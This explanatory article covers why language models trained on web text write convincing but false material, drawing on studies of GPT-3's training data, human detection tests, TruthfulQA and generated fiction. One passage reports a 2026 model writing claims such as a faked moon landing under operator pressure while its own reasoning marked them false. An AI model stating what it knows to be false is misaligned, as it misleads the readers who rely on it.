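# Risks of convincing text generated by language models trained on web data

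## How a model trained on web pages learns to write

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns to do this from its training corpus, a very large body of existing writing, much of it from the web. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and produce news articles, fiction, essays and computer code that can pass for human work.

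The risks arise because how a text reads is a poor guide to whether it is sound. A generated article can have the layout, quotations and measured tone of a news agency report and still get the facts wrong. Generated code can run and still contain a security hole. Sometimes this happens by accident, as when a chatbot gives a wrong answer to an honest question, but people also use the models deliberately to write misleading or partisan material in bulk. The way the models are trained helps explain why they reproduce the style of a news story much more reliably than they get its content right.

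### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In Anthropic's model Claude, a token covers about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text for that model, which was released in September 2026, at more than ten trillion tokens. The sources include pages from OpenAI's own web crawler, text that other models generated, material that people wrote for training, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplied most of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

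Training sets the same exercise at every position in this text: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to each token that could come next. The training software then looks up the token that really does come next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, so that this token gets a little more probability. The quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is

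average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact followed. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. The smaller the probability, the larger the penalty, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, pushing this average down amounts to making the corpus as a whole as probable as possible.

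Given the start of a news sentence, "Officials said the warehouse fire killed", a half-trained model might assign these (invented) probabilities to the next token: "at" 0.20, "several" 0.10, "twelve" 0.05, "nine" 0.05, "bicycle" 0.0001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The next word on the page is "twelve", so the loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If later adjustments raise the probability of "twelve" to 0.20, the loss falls to about 1.6.

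During training, a language model predicts the next token at trillions of positions in its corpus, and anything that makes those predictions more accurate lowers its loss. Genre helps a great deal. After a place name, a date and a dash, "officials said" is far more likely than "once upon a time". A report of a fire usually goes on to give a death toll, quote a spokesperson and mention the investigation. Tabloids and medical journals differ in vocabulary, sentence length and tone, and a model has a lower loss if its predictions follow those differences. The model can therefore learn the conventions of a news story from regularities in the corpus, without anyone writing them down as rules.

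### Likely text and true text

The formula has no term for what happened in the fire. Suppose that the corpus holds ten reports with the sentence above. Seven copied an early, mistaken toll of twelve, and three give the corrected toll of nine. A model that splits its probability in the same proportion, 0.7 on "twelve" and 0.3 on "nine", has an average loss of 0.61 on these ten tokens, the lowest possible. A model with 0.9 on the true figure and 0.1 on the false one has a loss of 1.64, so further training on these pages would move its probabilities back towards the mistake. According to *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations (a model's plausible false statements), a primary source of these errors is that a corpus repeats some claims more often than others.

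Truth might still have an advantage, because a problem has one right answer and many different wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models and mathematics problems. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct version. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters put 59% on it. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the figure was 48.8%, slightly below half mostly because the false solutions were shorter. The models then favoured whichever version was more common, preferring the false one in 72% of comparisons when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, and in 90% at four to one.

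Larger models, up to three billion parameters, showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. With one false rule of a different design, however, the models shifted somewhat toward the correct answer, for reasons Krestnikov could not establish. The percentages do not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and learn from web pages rather than sums. The distinction between random and consistent errors probably does carry over, because a typing error differs from page to page, while a popular myth appears in much the same form everywhere.

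Models of GPT-3's generation repeated popular myths. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the training text. GPT-3's answers included the claims that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis and that coughing can help to stop a heart attack. The best version answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

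The 58% is not a general error rate, because Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and some of the remaining failures may come from odd phrasing. The finding that larger models did worse is more telling, because a model that predicts the corpus better should also reproduce its myths better.

Even if every web page were correct, a model trained on them could still get facts wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn how birthdays are written from millions of examples, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

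Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, by checking whether it gives them more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. The classifier can be nearly perfect on spelling, because the corpus is full of usable patterns, but it does badly on obscure people's birthdays, so the model must sometimes state false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from this training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A program that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting the corpus.

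### Why the same prompt gives different texts

A trained model generates an article token by token rather than retrieving a finished one. It takes a prompt, the text that a user supplies for it to continue or answer, and computes probabilities for the next token. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. With the split from the warehouse example, about seven articles in ten would report twelve deaths and three would report nine. Each draw also changes the probabilities of later tokens. Once the text contains "twelve", a later mention of "the twelve victims" becomes probable, so an article can be consistent even when its death toll is wrong.

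A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, a split of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.84 and 0.16. At temperatures close to zero, the most likely token nearly always wins. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero. A single instruction can therefore yield hundreds of differently worded articles, which makes copies harder to spot. During sampling, a developer can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can later recognise.

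### From GPT-3 to a 2026 chatbot

In 2020, the prompt was almost the only way to steer GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example of the task, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three cases, and the examples work by changing which continuation is likely.

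Examples in a prompt can change how a language model continues it, as one test by Brown and colleagues shows. GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicated that it should stop after one word, and many longer continuations would also be good English. It scored 76% without examples, slightly lower with one, and 86% with several completed fill-in-the-blank passages placed first. Similarly, a few news articles at the start of a prompt make another news article the likely continuation.

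The prompt and the output had to share a window of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 500 times as large. Few-shot prompting still works in 2026, but users need it less because chatbots respond to plain instructions.

Post-training, which the GPT-3 of 2020 did not have, adjusts the model's parameters further after it has learned from the corpus. It teaches the model to follow instructions, prefer some answers to others and refuse certain requests. In one common method, people rank two or more candidate texts, and the training rewards outputs that resemble the higher-ranked ones. Recent models also learn through trial and reward to write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes.

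Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the errors that the web repeats most. They argue that it does less to reduce guessing, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1. In a test on 41 topics without web search, the model declined to answer less often than its predecessor, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

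According to the same report, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when the operator's instructions pushed it that way, even though its written reasoning identified the claim as false. Post-training changes what a model writes by default, but the model can still write convincing text that departs from that default.

Retrieval is the other large difference. In 2020, GPT-3 answered "closed-book", from its parameters alone. A 2026 chatbot can look up documents while answering, often through a web search, and the software adds the results to the prompt, where they shift the probabilities like any other text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that on any turn Claude may either answer directly or search first. Retrieval lets an answer include the corrected death toll even if the corpus holds only the early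 one, but it also makes the answer depend on whatever pages the search returns.

### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and influence operations

Several terms for harmful content overlap, and researchers have argued about them for years. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. MediaWell's *Defining disinformation* quotes a narrower but also common usage from the researchers Wardle and Derakhshan, who reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods without an intention to harm. This narrower definition is hard to apply because, as the Resource Centre on Media Freedom points out, the intention is often unclear, and people who deceive on purpose can pretend to be mistaken.

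Whether generated text is misinformation or disinformation depends on the intention of the person who prompts the model or publishes the result. An editor who prints the false toll from the warehouse fire without checking it is spreading misinformation. Someone who prints it knowing it is false, to discredit the fire service, is spreading disinformation, but readers who then pass it on in good faith are spreading misinformation.

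Propaganda is content spread to advance a political cause, and it may be entirely true. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. It involves much besides writing. The charity Mercy Corps's definition of the related term "information operations", which InterAction reproduces, includes gathering intelligence on the targets and distributing the material systematically across social and traditional media. A language model can take over the drafting without solving an operation's other problems.

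### Four questions about a generated text

Suppose someone has a model write an article about a warehouse fire and puts it on a website. Researchers can test whether such articles pass as human by mixing them with human-written ones and asking readers which is which; if half are generated, guessing is right 50% of the time. Checking whether the article is accurate requires comparing it with the facts rather than relying on readers' impressions. Its persuasion effect is the change in belief or attitude it causes, which researchers measure against a control group or against the same readers' earlier answers. Only evidence about its audience can show whether it reaches anyone.

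Whether a text passes for human work, whether it is accurate, whether it persuades readers and how many people it reaches are largely independent questions. An article that everyone takes for human work may be correct in every detail, a false one may fail to persuade its readers, and a persuasive one may be on a site with no visitors. A clumsy text that nobody mistakes for journalism can still reach millions. Disinformation analysts made similar distinctions before chatbots became common. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinformation Glossary* (2023) describes a framework by James Pamment that separates a campaign's content, its distribution and audience, and its impact.

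Research methods tend to cover only part of this. Researchers who pay people to read an article can measure whether they believe it, but not whether it would have reached readers on its own. Researchers who investigate a real campaign can count posts and views, but they usually have no record of what the viewers believed beforehand.

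## GPT-3's training data and its news articles

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five collections of text. Brown and colleagues described how they chose and weighted these collections, and tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from real ones.

### The training mix

The largest collection was Common Crawl. WebText2 held web pages that OpenAI had gathered by following links, Books1 and Books2 were sets of books from the internet, and the last collection was English-language Wikipedia. OpenAI wanted the model to learn more from the texts it considered better, so it did not use the collections in proportion to their size.

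| Collection | Tokens available | Share of the corpus by size | Share of the training text | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The shares by size follow from the token counts, and the shares of the training text add up to 101% because of rounding. The last column gives the number of times that training went through each collection. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the 300 billion tokens, or 180 billion. That is 0.44 of the 410 billion available, so more than half of the filtered pages played no part in training. Wikipedia is so small that even a 3% share took training through it 3.4 times. (The published figures for WebText2 do not quite agree with each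 other, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes rather than 2.9.)

Dividing 3.4 by 0.44 gives 7.7, so a Wikipedia token appeared in training almost eight times as often as a Common Crawl token. This can greatly change what a model learns. Of the ten reports of the warehouse fire, seven gave the mistaken toll and three the correct one. If one of the correct reports is a Wikipedia article and the other nine reports are ordinary web pages, the correct toll has a weight of 7.7 + 2 = 9.7 against 7 for the mistaken one, and the best prediction gives the correct toll a probability of 58% instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues accepted that the model would fit the repeated texts a little too closely in exchange for better training data.

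### Filtering 45 terabytes of web pages

OpenAI started with 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed text. Filtering reduced this to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size.

The filter relied on a classifier, a small program that learns to sort documents into two groups. Its examples of good text came from curated collections such as the original WebText, Wikipedia and the web books. Its examples of everything else were raw Common Crawl pages. Once trained, it gave each page a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that resembled the good examples. The filtering software then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly yields small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the setting that OpenAI used, this works out as

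probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

OpenAI kept every page with a score of 1. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, a page with a score of 0.5 had less than a 3% chance, and a page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 512 chance. OpenAI made the selection partly random to include some pages unlike the curated collections.

The classifier scored pages by their words and could not check whether their claims were true. An article claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis shares most of its vocabulary with an article denying it, so the two would probably have had similar scores. The classifier favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia and published books, which may well be more accurate than the average web page. If they are, selecting similar pages would have improved accuracy indirectly.

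OpenAI also removed near-duplicate documents within each collection, which shrank the collections by about 10% on average. This affects false claims more directly, because a wrong agency report that dozens of sites have copied word for word would then count only once or a few times. Deduplication would not remove a myth that hundreds of people have each told in their own words.

### Tweets instead of news stories

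GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, could write a news story from only a plausible first sentence. GPT-3, though more than a hundred times larger, often failed at this. It often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, adding replies or follow-up tweets. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3's training data, which gave much less weight to news than GPT-2's did.

This is a reasonable prediction. "Officials said the warehouse fire killed twelve" could open a news report, but it could also be a complete social media post, which is usually followed by a reply. The prompt did not make the genre clear, so the model relied on patterns in its training data.

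Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to write short news articles reliably by putting three news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, also used three sample articles, but found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had more trouble with the structure of local news than with that of stories or recipes. The models sometimes started a new headline before finishing the current article.

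### The detection test

Brown and colleagues tested whether such articles pass as human-written, using the titles and subtitles of 25 articles that the news site Newser published in early 2020. None of these articles was in the training corpus. Each model wrote five versions of every article, and software picked the version closest in length to the original, so nobody could choose the best-written one. The originals averaged 215 words and the generated articles about 200.

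About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. Each participant saw all 25 titles, roughly half with the real article and the rest with a generated one. For half of the participants, the real and generated articles were swapped, so that each title appeared in both versions. Participants rated every article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing would give 50%.

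Another group judged articles by a deliberately bad model, which had 160 million parameters, no sample articles in its prompt and extra randomness in its sampling. These participants were right 86% of the time, so people were reading the articles and could spot poor ones. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, and 52% for the largest, with 175 billion. The decline in between was uneven (61% at 350 million parameters, 68% at 760 million, 55% at 13 billion). For the largest model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. People also spent more time on the larger models' articles, so reduced effort is unlikely to explain their lower accuracy.

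A longer text gives the reader more chances to notice a mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with 12 Reuters world news stories, which averaged 569 words, compared with 498 for GPT-3's versions. Participants saw each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, and answered comprehension questions, which both encouraged close reading. They were right 88% of the time about the bad model and again 52% of the time about GPT-3.

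Leaving out the "I don't know" answers makes little difference to these results. Such answers made up 7.8% of responses about the largest GPT-3 in the short test and 10.6% in the long one. If they had been random guesses between the two options instead, accuracy would still have rounded to 52% in both tests.

The choice of readers is a more serious limitation. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well an average internet user would do, so they recruited paid online workers from the general US population. In 2020, hardly any of them can have knowingly read GPT-3's output before. The test therefore measured how people did on their first encounter with this kind of text, not how they would do with practice.

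### Invented facts

GPT-3 could get the details of these stories right only by luck, because it had a title and a subtitle but no access to the events. Readers found "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split" the hardest article to identify, and only 12% of their judgements about it were correct. The article reports two days of intense debate, credits The Washington Post with several details and puts the denomination's membership at 12.5 million. It also says the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, that church merged with the Methodists in 1968 to create the United Methodist Church.

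The same article contradicts itself. It first describes the new denomination as theologically and socially conservative, as the subtitle requires. A few sentences later, the people leaving to form a new denomination are those who oppose the stricter rules on gay clergy. Few readers noticed the contradiction, though a careful reader could do so without knowing anything about Methodists.

Even the generated article that was easiest to identify was recognized with only 61% accuracy. The article was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's promise to wear the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony. GPT-3's text describes a red-carpet stunt with a paper bag and an argument on a talk show, in which the broadcaster Megyn Kelly tells Phoenix three times in a row that "you can change your mind". Brown and colleagues list such repetition among the signs of generated text, along with factual errors, non sequiturs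 and odd phrasing, but note that these signs are often too subtle for readers to notice.

Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the 52% figure describes readers who have only the text in front of them, which is probably how most people read most news. A web search would have exposed the Methodist article in a minute or two. Participants were also not asked whether they believed that the church had split in 1968.

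### Credibility and authorship

Kreps, McCain and Brundage had already studied the credibility of text generated by GPT-2 in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. According to *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the study found that people rated the model's political messages as no less credible than those by journalists.

GPT-2 wrote noticeably worse than GPT-3. When Clark and colleagues mixed GPT-2's news articles with human ones, readers identified the source 57% of the time, significantly better than guessing. The two studies used different texts and readers, so comparing them directly is risky, but they suggest that a text can be credible even if it doesn't always pass for human. This makes sense, because readers who aren't looking for a machine have no particular reason to ask who wrote a plausible report.

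### Three ways of training readers

Clark and colleagues also tried to improve readers' accuracy. They first had 780 participants each judge five stories, local news articles or recipes of a little over 100 words, half written by people and half by either GPT-2 or GPT-3. Participants answered on a four-point scale with no "I don't know" option. Accuracy was 57.9% for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3, which confirms the result of Brown and colleagues with a different scale and other kinds of text.

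Readers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two thirds of the time, and they identified only 37% of GPT-3's news articles as generated. Around half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" generated. This share was about the same for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, so readers were about as confident even though their accuracy had dropped to chance with GPT-3.

Clark and colleagues classified the reasons readers gave in 150 responses for judging a text human or machine-written, and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25% concerned content. GPT-3 was already good at form, so spelling and grammar could not help readers much. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking mistakes as a sign of a human and others as a sign of a machine. One of GPT-3's stories was about a pirate who would rather be at home with his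 wife and son, and a reader judged it human because a machine would not understand such a wish. GPT-3 did not need to understand the wish to write about it, since sentimental pirates are common enough in stories.

A further 1,170 people received one of three short lessons before judging GPT-3's texts:

- Instructions told them to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar, spelling and style. Accuracy was 52%.
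- Examples gave them three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- Comparison showed them three pairs of texts that began with the same prompt, one human and one generated. Accuracy was 53%.

Only the lesson with examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when Clark and colleagues pooled all three kinds of text. For news alone, accuracy rose from 51% to 53%. The lesson did change how people read, doubling the share of reasons that concerned content to 50%, but this better focus did not make them much more accurate. The lessons were very short, however. Three examples are not many for learning to recognise a style, and the researchers had deliberately kept the training cheap enough for ordinary online surveys.

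### People who use chatbots often

By 2025 many people read the output of language models every working day, which gave them far more practice than Clark and colleagues could offer. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The human articles came from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic. A model wrote a counterpart to each one from its title, subtitle, length and publication name, without the sample articles that GPT-3 needed.

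The first batch had 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for purposes other than writing. They labelled 57% of the generated articles as generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five often used the models to write or edit. They correctly identified 93% of the generated articles and mislabelled 3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback from the researchers.

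These five people then judged four more batches. The first three came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five to list the clues they relied on, then instructed o1-pro to avoid those clues. Across all 300 articles, the five's majority vote was wrong once. Only one of the software detectors in the study did about as well.

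Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure. The frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the non-users suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. Some clues were specific to news. The experts in a generated article tend to all speak in the same formal way, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles contained somebody named Emily or Sarah.

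This striking result rests on five people who were not a random sample of chatbot users. One of the first five freelancers had an almost perfect score, and the researchers then looked for four others with a similar background. The majority vote also doesn't show how badly one of the five did on o1-pro. This person had caught at least 87% of the generated articles in each of the first three batches, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. They took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both, so a clue that works for one model can mislead a reader about the next.

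When people try to recognise generated text, knowing the subject well does not seem to make up for not knowing how the models write. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes several tests on professionals. In one, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the generated passages in the style of German academic theses and 64% of the human-written ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish generated from expert answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions.

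Feedback helps ordinary readers recognize generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native speakers of Czech saw pairs of texts and chose the one written by a human. Those who learned the right answer immediately after each choice became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their results. Those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain. This helps explain the small gains in Clark's study, where the lesson with examples gave feedback on only three texts.

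Loth and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a study with 1,054 participants and news fragments by six models. Participants who were asked about the source of the fragments gave human and generated text scores that did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were generated. If the judgements divided in the same way, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human text. The published totals are also hard to reconcile, because they report that each participant judged at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgements. Consistent with Russell's results, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately.

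The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. This figure alone does not give their accuracy, which also depends on how often they correctly identified humans. That matters because Clark's readers chose "human" for most texts, whether a person or a model had written them. The figure does suggest that most people in the study were no better at noticing a machine in conversation than in a written passage.

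Outside an experiment, nobody tells readers whether they were right to suspect that a text was generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book's author of using AI, but does not establish whether the reviewers are right. The tests by Russell and by Loth used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is also uncertain how well frequent users would recognise text from the models of late 2026. The evidence suggests that some people can learn to recognise the writing patterns of models they know, but that most readers cannot rely on noticing generated text.

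### Popular misconceptions

Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers hardly used it as a clue. Lin and colleagues studied accuracy directly in *TruthfulQA* by testing GPT-3 on common misconceptions.

Lin and colleagues distinguish imitative falsehoods from errors a model makes because it has not learned enough. GPT-3 made the second kind of error when it gave the product of 1,241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A larger model should make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

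Some of the imitative falsehoods come from fiction. When asked which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire in real life, its answer was to invite the person in and drive a stake through them. As with the tweets, the wording of the question prompted a continuation typical of a genre, and that continuation was false.

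Lin and colleagues checked whether odd phrasing or their selection of questions could explain why the larger models did worse. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to select the questions. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for a good part of the false answers, although they cannot rule out every other weakness.

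GPT-3's best score of 58% also makes its answers look better than they were. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so even "No comment" qualified. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% for the human participant. Another 42% were informative but false, the kind most likely to mislead someone. Larger models generally gave more informative answers, which made their errors more of a problem.

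The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post from the benchmark's team, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. The best model it covers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level on a version of the test that offers one true and one false answer. Post-training explains part of the change, since post-trained models score well above other models of similar general ability. But larger models now also seem to do better before any post-training, which the simple account of imitation would not predict. One possible reason is that the questions and answers have been on the web since 2021 and may be in newer training corpora. Developers cannot easily prevent this. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's corpus, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much.

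Multiple-choice scores have a further weakness, because the true answers look different from the false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The two-answer version, introduced in response, reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A basic classifier using only features such as negation, hedging and length, without the questions, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Removing the pairs with the most revealing features left 476 of 790, and these ranked 14 models in nearly the same order as the full set. The test is therefore still useful for comparing models, but a score of 70% or 80% does not mean that a model has the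 facts right on 70% or 80% of popular myths.

More recent measurements instead count the false claims in a model's ordinary answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, according to the *Public evidence library*, an online catalogue of published claims. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the number of inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. These are large improvements between two closely related models, and they cover more kinds of error than popular myths. Both figures are relative, however, and GPT-5.5 Instant still made nearly half as many hallucinated claims as GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes questions.

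## Generated fiction and the books behind it

Readers don't expect a short story to report real events, so accuracy matters less in fiction than in news, and the quality of the prose matters more. The 2021 detection test by Clark and colleagues included stories by GPT-3 but did not measure their quality. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) did, by comparing the models' writing with that of trained writers.

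### Trained writers against models

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, which the writer had to write anew. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit.

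The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using few-shot prompting. For a second condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and split the texts into short excerpts. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to write such excerpts from descriptions of their content. They left the passage that the writers had to recreate out of the training data.

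The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one generated by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. To assess quality, the judges chose the better-written passage. To assess style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The table shows the share of judgements that favoured the model.

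| Judges | Question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained readers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The trained readers' odds ratio for style after fine-tuning was 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the model's passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Each of these is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.9, so trained readers chose the model's passage about 2.9 times for every time they chose the writer's, or 74% of the time. The prompting column was calculated the same way. The 58% for quality is the least certain of the fine-tuning results, with a 95% confidence interval from 52%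 to 63%.

The reversal among trained readers is large, but it rests on only 30 generated passages, one per author, each paired with three human ones. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and lapses in logic in the generated passages before anyone judged them, and the researchers describe no similar clean-up of the human passages. But the models came out ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, with a statistically significant lead for 21, so a few lucky passages cannot explain the result.

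General readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance, so their preferences are weaker evidence of a shared standard of good writing. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analysed the reasons that judges gave. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Trained readers paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to particular images, but they could also be drawn to an easy read. After learning which passages a model had written, one worried about having chosen the more readable text over the more unusual one.

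Detection software had even more trouble than readers with the fine-tuned passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The figures for GPTZero were 91% and 0%.

Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have earned about $25,000 for the same amount of text. The model's cost excludes the labour of steering it and editing its output, which for a novel could easily cost more than the computing.

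### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

GPT-3's corpus included two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, and later models have learned from many more. A general corpus of web pages and books contains plenty of good prose in many styles, but a chatbot given little direction uses only a small part of this range.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five versions of the request "write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

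The name Elias occurs 2,428 times per million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in fiction from the web. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would rarely use the name. Hamilton and Mimno looked for its source in the training data of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is public. The most likely source is post-training, though even there only about 4% of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the first stage, where the model imitates examples, and 8.0% and 10.9% in the later stages, where it learns from preferences and rewards. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would make a lonely lighthouse keeper a safe choice.

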